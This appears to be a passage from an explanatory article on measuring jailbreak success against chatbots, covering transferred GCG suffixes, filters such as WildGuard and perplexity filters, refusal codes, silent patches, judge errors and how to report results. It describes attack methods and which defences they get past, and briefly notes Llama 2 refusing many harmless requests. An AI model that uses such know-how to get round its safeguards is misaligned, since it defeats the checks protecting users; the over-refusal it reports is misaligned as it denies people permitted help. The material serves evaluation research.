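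A defence layer's share of the blocks can vary. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) placed WildGuard, a text-only filter, in front of two open-weight models that accept text and images. Each test used 100 harmful requests. When WildGuard blocks a request, the user receives a fixed message and the model never runs, so the researchers could count these blocks exactly. A separate model judged which of the remaining replies were refusals.

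| What WildGuard received | Blocked by WildGuard | Refused by the model | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder without the request | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 99% is a product of the test design, because a deployed filter would have only the text the attacker sent. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of several other evaluations and found that the data formats make this mistake easy, though they didn't find another published result that it had inflated. The results in the other two rows could occur in real use. A paper could report any of the three as the result of the same filter on the same models.

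The number of requests a filter blocks also overstates how much harm it prevents. With the disguised requests, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 out of 100, but harmful answers fell by only 9 to 20 in four comparisons with the same models without the filter, and one of those reductions was not statistically significant. Roughly a third to two thirds of its blocks therefore stopped an answer that would have been harmful. The categories also overlap. In one test, the 28 blocks, 34 refusals and 48 harmful answers out of 100 requests add up to 110, so at least ten replies must have counted as both refusals and harmful answers.

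In a more extreme case, InternVL3-8B, one of the same models, was tested behind each of two filters, with requests in a form that only one filter could read. With that filter, all 100 replies were refusals, 99 of them from the filter. With the other, 91 were refusals, all from the model. To an outsider, the filters would have looked almost equally good. The difference was clear with Pixtral-12B, which tends to answer such requests. It gave harmful answers to 60% of them with no filter, 2% with the filter that could read them, and about 60% with filters that could not.

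### The suffixes that stopped working

Patches also make results depend on when an attack is tested. Chao and colleagues shared their GCG suffixes with leading AI companies before publishing them. They report that after publication, the success rate on the GPT models fell to about 5%, "likely due to safety patches". The rate on GPT-4 was already 4%, so the fall must have been on GPT-3.5, where the rate had been 47%. With 100 requests, that drop is much too large to be chance.

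It is less clear what caused the fall. The model was a dated version, GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106. If OpenAI kept the weights of dated versions fixed, it must have changed something around the model, such as a filter. Otherwise, it may have retrained the model. Chao and colleagues date the tests to 5 June 2024 but don't make clear whether they mean the original experiment or the repeat. They also don't report trying new suffixes from the same search, so GPT-3.5 may have become harder to attack with any suffix, or OpenAI may have blocked only the published strings.

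Chao and colleagues also suspect that a patch explains why a popular hand-written jailbreak had a 0% success rate on both GPT models. The evidence for this is weaker, because the same jailbreak also scored 0% on Llama 2, which they could run from published weights that nobody had patched in the meantime. A 0% success rate suggests a patch only if the jailbreak had worked on the same system before.

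Meade and colleagues drew few conclusions from closed models because providers may patch them without notice and may run unknown filters around them. Unknown filters make it impossible to attribute an attack's failure to the model, even on a single day. Possible patches also make comparisons between days less reliable.

### Harmless requests with the same suffix

An outsider can learn something about the filters by adding the same suffix to harmless requests. Suppose a system answers 95% of harmless requests without the suffix but only 10% with it, and answers 1% of harmful requests with the suffix. Some part of the system is reacting to the suffix regardless of the request. If an input filter alone causes the drop, and it treats harmful and harmless requests alike, then the share of requests it lets through, a, is 0.10/0.95, or about 11%. If there is also no output filter, the model complies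 with about 9.5% of the harmful requests that reach it, even though the system as a whole answers only 1%.

If the system instead answers the harmless requests as often with the suffix as without it, the suffix alone isn't causing the failures. Some layer is then recognising the harmful content, but this control doesn't show whether that layer is the model or a filter.

The 9.5% estimate could also be wrong. The model itself may react to the suffix, as GPT-4 did in 2023 when it asked for clarification of long strings. A filter may accept an odd string after a harmless request and reject it after a harmful one, in which case a is lower than 11% and c is higher than 9.5%.

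The harmless requests also need to be tested without the suffix, because some models refuse many of them anyway. JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. Chao and colleagues found that Llama 2 refused more than 60% of these harmless requests with no added defence, compared with 9% for Vicuna. A researcher who tested Llama 2 only with the suffix might blame the suffix for all of those refusals.

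The choice of harmless requests also matters. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests sent as plain text. Their results imply that it also blocked about 78% of harmless requests chosen to look harmful, but only 13% of ordinary ones. A system tested only on the ordinary ones would seem much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones than it is when the harmless ones look harmful.

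Harmless requests can also reveal that a filter isn't reading the input. When WildGuard received only a placeholder, it blocked no harmful requests and no harmless requests of either kind. Zhang and colleagues knew this was because the filter couldn't read the requests, but to an outsider the same pattern could also mean that there was no filter.

### Refusal codes

Some APIs report how a request ended. Anthropic distinguishes three types of refusal. When a classifier stops the reply, the API returns the stop reason "refusal", with a category and an explanation. When input fails validation, the API returns an error. When the model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. A researcher can record these outcomes separately, and so count at least some blocks without guessing from the wording.

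*BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical safety, distinguishes the model's refusals from the provider's blocks for several systems. Its main analysis counts a blocked request as disclosing nothing harmful, because that is what the user experiences. The benchmark also reports the number of blocks separately, and a second analysis excludes blocked requests.

Excluding the blocks doesn't necessarily recover the model's own compliance rate. In the invented system with both filters, suppose an outsider can recognise blocks but can't tell whether they happened before or after the model. The outsider sees 780 blocks, 200 refusals by the model and 20 harmful answers. If all the blocks came before the model, it complied with 20 of the 220 requests it received, or 9%. If they all came after the model and each stopped a harmful answer, it complied with 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The true rate is 50%.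 A second analysis that excludes the blocks would give 9%, the lowest rate the counts allow. For the system with only an input filter, excluding the blocks gives the correct rate.

A code doesn't always identify one layer either. In its guide to building agents, Anthropic recommends checking for the same "refusal" code as the simplest way to detect that "the model declines a request", but its streaming page attributes that code to classifiers. The information available to outsiders also changes. In an earlier version of the streaming page, Anthropic said the code came with no refusal message, but the current version describes a category and an explanation.

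A script that handles the codes carelessly can record a blocked attack as having worked. Anthropic returns a stopped reply as a successful response, not an error, along with any text the model had already written. A script that checks only for errors and refusal phrases would count that partial text as a harmful answer. Counting every stopped reply as safe can also be wrong, because the partial text may already contain harmful details.

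OpenAI's error code for cybersecurity blocks, cyber_policy, can mean either that OpenAI judged one request suspicious or that it has suspended the account's access. After a suspension, every request fails, whatever it contains. Suppose a researcher sends 388 requests, the system answers 20 of the first 100 harmfully, and OpenAI then suspends access. Counting all the later errors as failed attacks would give a success rate of 5% instead of 20%. The formula for the standard error would also be wrong, because it assumes that earlier requests don't affect later ones.

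Where the codes are missing or ambiguous, an outsider can try to infer where a refusal came from. Hackett and Garraghan (2026), cited by Zhang and colleagues, separated blocks from model refusals using status codes, response times and wording. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly reported blocks, was 0.98 out of 1. But the method might be less accurate on a commercial system whose developer hasn't labelled any examples. And even an outsider who classified every refusal correctly wouldn't know how the model would have answered a request that never reached it.

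Some studies do not separate the model's refusals from blocks by the defences around it when they score results. For commercial models, Zhang and colleagues counted every empty reply as a refusal, partly to allow for filtering by the provider. That is reasonable for measuring the whole system, but it doesn't show which replies the provider filtered, so they have exact counts of filter blocks only for the filters they ran themselves.

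### Repeating the test on a later date

If a researcher saves the suffixes and sends them again later, a change in the success rate may reveal a patch. The second test should also include new suffixes from the same search. If the old suffixes fail and the new ones still work, the developer has probably blocked the old ones without making the system much more robust. If both fail, the defence is probably broader. One new suffix isn't enough, because it could fail due to an unlucky random seed.

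Smaller changes are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found that results from separate rounds of data collection differed by up to 10 points. A fall from 12% to 5% is within that range, unlike a fall from 47% to 5%. Repeating the test several times before any suspected patch would show how much the rate normally varies.

A separate test, from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), can check for unannounced changes to the model itself. It sends a very short prompt every hour, records the probabilities that the model gives its output tokens, and compares each day's samples with the previous day's, at an estimated cost of $0.14 a year. The study found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve a model) from 7 providers. Two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes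 regularly.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. An open-weight model is therefore not guaranteed to be a stable target when someone else runs it. Researchers who use one to make or compare suffixes can avoid this problem by running it themselves.

Not every API reports token probabilities. For those that do not, *You've Changed* (2025) describes a method that compares text the service generated on different dates, using a standard statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Both methods can detect that something has changed, but not whether the change matters for safety. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), which presents a third method, lists possible causes that include further training, a new system prompt and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. A provider might quantise a model simply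 to reduce costs.

Repeating an attack alongside these tests can still help to show whether the model or its defences changed. If the attack succeeds less often while the model's behaviour on harmless prompts stays the same, a new filter is a more likely explanation than retraining. Retraining is still possible, because a small amount of safety training might alter harmful answers and leave the harmless ones almost untouched. If the behaviour on harmless prompts does change, the developer may also have updated a filter on the same day.

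### Known filters and unfiltered access

Researchers can put their own filters around an open model, which lets them see every stage. One such filter measures perplexity, or how unlikely a text is according to a language model. GCG's suffixes usually have high perplexity. In the JailbreakBench experiments, a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 80% to 3%, while the rate for PAIR, which uses readable prompts, stayed at 69%. Chao and colleagues had sent attacks optimised on the unprotected model, so the 3% reflects how well the filter recognised those suffixes rather than Vicuna's own tendency to comply.

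*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared defences at different stages by testing several attacks and filters on two target models. Each cell gives one figure for each target, always in the same order.

| Attack | No filter | Perplexity filter | Filter labelled PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSN | 79.3%, 88.0% | 0.7%, 2.0% | 36.3%, 59.3% |
| "Adaptive" | 83.3%, 92.7% | 83.3%, 92.7% | 0.0%, 0.0% |

The perplexity filter stopped nearly all of the DSN attacks and none of the others, while PG stopped only some of the DSN attacks but all of the others. The value of a therefore depends on both the attack and the filter. Even if an outsider could estimate it for a company's filter using one kind of attack, the estimate wouldn't apply to another kind.

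These experiments show how far filters can lower an attack's success rate without any change to the model, but not which filters a particular company uses or how it has set them. A researcher could find that attacks succeed 2% of the time against both a commercial chatbot and an open model with a perplexity filter, but they might also succeed 2% of the time against a well-trained model with no filter.

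An outsider would learn more from access to the commercial model without its filters. OpenAI gives some life-science organisations a less restricted version of its services through a special access programme. For cybersecurity, it offers verified users fewer interruptions from its monitors and mentions more permissive models for some researchers. These programmes exist to support legitimate work, and approval for that work doesn't necessarily include permission to test jailbreaks.

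Suppose a developer does allow the test, and the same suffixes and requests succeed 50% of the time without filters and 2% with them. The filters then let through 4% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Separating the effects of the input and output filters would require turning them off one at a time. The estimate also holds only if the filters are the only difference between the two versions. A "more permissive" model may have had different refusal training, in which case the 50% would not apply to the model in the public product. The researcher would need the developer to confirm that both versions use the same weights, system prompt and routing.

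## What does a low transfer rate prove about safety?

Suppose a chatbot answers harmfully 2% of the time when researchers send it transferred suffixes. Those answers prove that the chatbot is vulnerable, and the low rate shows only that these particular suffixes usually don't work on it.

One confirmed harmful answer is enough to show that q(s,p) is above zero for that suffix and request. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of testing an "existence proof". Their criticism of success rates doesn't apply to it, because it isn't used to estimate how often an attack works. For example, one success in 388 attempts is compatible with a true rate as low as 0.013% for that suffix.

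A low success rate for one attack is weak evidence that a model will resist others. In their review of jailbreaks, Xu and colleagues got no harmful answers from o1-mini with an adaptive attack that combines a prompt template with a search over tokens. They appear to have used 200 requests, which would put the true rate for that attack below about 1.5%. But ReNeLLM, an attack that hides the request inside a harmless-looking task, succeeded on 68.5% of requests to the same model. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the adaptive attack succeeded on 5.0% of requests and ReNeLLM on 79.5%.

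### When a success rate is a lower bound

The worst case, as defined earlier, allows the attacker to use the most damaging suffix for each request. Let M(p) be the probability of a harmful answer to request p with that suffix. Any suffix that a researcher has tried was also a candidate for the maximum, so q(s,p) can't exceed M(p). This remains true after averaging over requests and suffixes:

average rate ≤ rate of the best single suffix ≤ E[M(p)] = worst case

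A measured transfer rate therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case if four conditions hold:

- The judge doesn't count harmless answers as harmful.
- The requests are a random sample of the harmful requests that the claim covers.
- The claim is about the same system that the researcher tested.
- The rate counts one response per request.

Even then, the bound is the lower end of the confidence interval, because the measured rate may be high by chance. The calculation uses ASR, not ΔASR, because a harmful answer counts whether or not the suffix caused it.

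An any-success rate breaks the last condition. If M(p) is 10% for every request, five attempts can give an any-success rate of 41%, four times the worst case for a single attempt. There is a simple correction. The chance that at least one of k responses is harmful can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is at most k × M(p). Therefore

worst case ≥ any-success rate / k

In this example, the correction gives 8.2%, safely below 10%. In the 2023 results for PaLM-2, one suffix succeeded on 36.1% of requests when the model had eight chances to respond, which implies a worst case of at least 4.5% for a single response. The 66.0% for all four strings allowed up to 32 responses and implies only 2.1%. (Both bounds ignore sampling and judging errors.)

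This argument applies wherever a suffix came from, so the success rate of an adaptive attack is also only a lower bound on vulnerability, though often a higher one than the transfer rate.

### How the bound breaks

Judges that count harmless answers as harmful are the most common threat to the bound. With f again standing for the judge's false positive rate,

true rate ≥ (observed rate − f) / (1 − f)

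This formula doesn't need the judge's miss rate, because missed harmful answers can only make the observed rate too low. *JailMeter* (2026) tested a judge that was right 80% of the time, but only 53% of the answers it called harmful were harmful. The judge's published scores imply an f of about 21%, so a target that never gave a harmful answer would still have an observed success rate of about 21%. An observed rate of 24% would guarantee only that the true rate is at least 3.8%.

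A judge's overall accuracy can hide this problem, especially when most attacks fail. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, GPT-5-mini correctly judged 85.9% of the attacks on GPT-5, but only 29.4% of the attacks it called successful had worked. Hofer and colleagues used its verdicts only to guide the TAP search, so these errors don't affect their published rates.

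Published error rates may not help, because they can differ between sets of responses, as the JailbreakBench results showed. The automated judge in the MLCommons benchmark wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses in a human-labelled set. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share in the benchmark itself, where the overall unsafe rate under attack was only 18.65%. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise and grade each system relative to a reference system.

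A judge's error rate can also depend on the target model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe responses for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Checking every apparent success keeps these errors from inflating the lower bound, even if nobody looks for harmful answers that the judge missed.

The bound can also be wrong if the benchmark includes requests that the model is allowed to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier benchmark had listed as violating rules on political activity. They found that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one request, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. An answer to an acceptable request isn't evidence of a vulnerability, even if the judge applies its instructions correctly.

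Finally, the bound applies only to the system the researcher tested. If an attack succeeded before a company patched its chatbot, it proves only that the old version was vulnerable. Someone has to repeat the attack on the new version to find out whether it still works.

### The case for a cheap, repeatable check

A researcher can save a set of suffixes and send them to every new version of a chatbot. If the judge and the requests also stay the same, a large change in the success rate points to a change in the chatbot. Adaptive attacks are harder to compare because their results also depend on the attacker's skill. For example, TAP did far better against GPT-5 when a stronger model wrote the attacks.

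Tests with transferred suffixes also resemble what some real attackers do. A provider may suspend an account that keeps sending high-risk requests, so someone with one account may not be able to test many variations. Other attackers have no technical skill and copy a string that somebody published. The success rate of ready-made suffixes is a better estimate of what these people can do than the success rate of an expert with unlimited access.

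However, the test takes little computing time only once the suffixes exist. In the experiments by Hofer and colleagues, one universal GCG search took about 22 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, while a universal TAP search took 2.4 hours. Reusing the suffixes avoids repeating the search for every test, but it also gives developers time to block them or train on them. Maple and colleagues keep their attacks secret partly for this reason. An outsider can't keep suffixes secret from the company that runs the target, so a fair repeat of the test needs some new ones, which means more searching.

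### The case that a low rate gives false reassurance

A developer could lower the transfer rate by training a model to refuse anything that looks like GCG's output, without making it any more resistant to readable attacks. The rate would then improve much more than the model's safety. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) re-tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks and reached success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported near-zero rates for most of the 12.

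*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) provides similar evidence from recent commercial models. It tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Three models voted on every apparent success, which should have removed many of the false ones. Most attacks failed, and fixed disguises hardly ever worked. The successes came mainly from adaptive attacks that revised their prompts repeatedly. Transferred suffixes are also fixed before they reach the target, so tests that use only them could miss most of the remaining vulnerability.

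Supporters of transfer tests can reply that an adaptive attack usually needs many queries, which gives account monitoring a chance to stop it. That is reasonable, but it makes the system's safety depend on the monitoring, and a test that sends a few finished suffixes doesn't measure how well the monitoring works. Supporters can also point out that a failed adaptive attack doesn't prove safety either, because a better attacker might later succeed against the same model.

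The warning about false reassurance is convincing for low transfer rates, but high rates are still useful evidence. If suffixes from a small open model work on 30% of requests, the system is vulnerable even to attackers who can't adapt, and researchers don't need a more sophisticated test to learn this.

### The case that outsiders can't interpret the result

An outside tester may not be able to tell whether a low transfer rate is due to the model, a filter or an unannounced patch. The developer can check which version answered each request and whether the model or a filter stopped each failed attack.

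Knowing which defense stopped an attack matters even to someone who cares only about the whole system, because it helps predict what other attacks would do. A researcher who knew that a perplexity filter had stopped the suffixes would expect readable prompts to get through, as PAIR's did in the JailbreakBench experiments. A researcher who thought the model's training had stopped them might not expect that.

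The argument is weaker for successful attacks, because anyone who reads a harmful answer can see without the developer's help that the system's defences failed. The developer's records also can't show whether an untried attack would succeed, so they can't be used to answer the objection that attackers adapt.

Depending on developers creates a problem, because they can decide what testers see. Maple and colleagues say verification should rely on retained evidence and independent review, not only on a developer's statements. For the MLCommons benchmark, they keep the prompts, responses, human labels and scores so that authorised auditors can check them.

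Developers could provide more useful access without revealing a model's weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the configuration for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If nothing else differs, testing both with the same suffixes would show how much those safeguards contribute.

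The three arguments are mostly compatible because they concern different uses of the rate. Transferred suffixes can reveal a weakness or a change between versions, and researchers can use them to estimate the risk from people who rely on ready-made attacks. A low rate can't show that a system would resist a capable attacker. Researchers can explain the low rate with the developer's help, but the rate still isn't an upper bound on the worst case.

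### What developers and governments report

Developers publish some jailbreak results, but the headline figures don't isolate transferred suffixes. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If testers chose some of the attacks because they had worked on earlier models, the comparison will favour the newer model. The 91.5% also can't be converted directly into an attack success rate, because a response that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily harmful.

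The system card for Astra describes two kinds of test that match two of the positions above. OpenAI tests the model against jailbreaks found in earlier testing, a repeatable check like sending saved suffixes. It also runs new rounds of automated attacks with its latest internal attack systems. The card describes further jailbreak testing by people inside and outside the company.

Anthropic has also moved beyond fixed prompts. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, it says it updated its tests of longer conversations to reflect new threats and adversarial behaviour. The card for the older Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on how well the model resists prompt injection by adaptive attackers.

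Developers have little need for transferred suffixes when they test their own models, because they have the weights and can run a search such as GCG directly. Transfer is mainly useful to people without access to the weights.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests, and expert testers found one jailbreak that worked on all of them, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. The Decoder reports that this took six hours. A success rate leaves out this time, which is useful because a system that experts can break in six hours is less secure than one that takes them six months, even if the final success rate is 100% for both.

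OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked. The 100% rate therefore shows that the earlier system was vulnerable, but not whether the final one was. OpenAI's cooperation helped AISI run the test but didn't guarantee that AISI could test the version the public received.

The MLCommons benchmark is closer to a transfer test. Maple and colleagues tuned each attack's settings on three models, then ran the attacks unchanged on eight systems. One of the three models was also among the eight systems, which they acknowledge may have exaggerated its vulnerability. Role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time on average, while attacks based on encoding, direct instructions to override the rules, or small changes to the text averaged between 12.0% and 14.9%. Because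 the attack set is secret, readers can't tell whether it includes optimised suffixes.

### How to report one study

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, including whether attacks are direct or transferred, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack where relevant. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* adds that methods being compared should get the same number of responses and that reports should cover repeated attempts. Below is an example of a report on transferred suffixes that follows this advice, with invented results.

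| What to report | Invented study |
|---|---|
| Source models | Three named open-weight chatbots from different developers, attacked together |
| Optimiser seeds | 30, each producing one universal suffix, with none left out |
| Requests | 25 for the search and 100 held-out ones for the test, half of them on topics absent from the search |
| Target and date | Exact model version, through the API with default settings, 1 to 3 September 2026 |
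| Responses | One for each combination of suffix and request, 3,000 in total |
| Judge error | The judge flagged 110 responses, and people confirmed 60; people found no harmful answers in a random 600 of the rest |
| Baseline | Each request sent 30 times without a suffix, with 15 harmful answers in 3,000 (0.5%) |
| Average rate | 60 in 3,000 (2.0%), a ΔASR of 1.5 points |
| 95% interval for the average rate | 0.2% to 4.2% |
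| Any-success rate | 31% of requests over 30 suffixes, compared with 5% over 30 attempts without one |
| Control on the source models | The suffixes succeeded on an average of 64% of the held-out requests |
| Control with harmless requests | The target answered 96% without a suffix and 40% with one |

The held-out requests include new topics because an attack can work on new requests but fail in a new setting. Hofer and colleagues found that universal TAP attacks on GPT-5 worked on new combinations of tasks in familiar environments, but never in the travel environment, which they had left out of the search.

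Without the human check, the study would have reported an average of 3.7%, almost twice the confirmed rate. None of the 600 unflagged responses was harmful, so the judge probably missed harmful answers in fewer than 0.5% of the rest. Including those could raise the average by about half a percentage point.

The interval is wide because the suffixes varied so much in effectiveness. Four of them succeeded on 24, 18, 12 and 6 of the 100 requests, and the other 26 never worked. To calculate the interval, the researchers repeatedly drew 30 suffixes at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and recorded the average success rate each time. Treating all 3,000 responses as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow interval of 1.5% to 2.5%.

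The controls help explain the low average of 2%. The suffixes worked well on their source models, so the search didn't fail. The target also answered far fewer harmless requests when a suffix followed them, so the researchers can't credit the low average to refusal training.

They also tested the best suffix again, on 200 new requests drawn at random from the same collection, because its 24% success rate may have been partly luck. It succeeded on 44 (22%), and people confirmed every success. The lower 95% confidence limit is about 17%, so the worst-case rate for requests of this kind is probably at least that high, more than eight times the average. Reporting only the average would have hidden the study's most important result.

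The researchers keep the suffixes and harmful answers private but let authorised auditors inspect them. Next to the headline figure, they state what it estimates: "The 2.0% is the average probability that this version of the chatbot, tested through its API on 1 to 3 September 2026, gives a harmful answer to one of our 100 held-out requests on a single attempt, when the request is followed by a universal suffix from one run of our search on the three source models."
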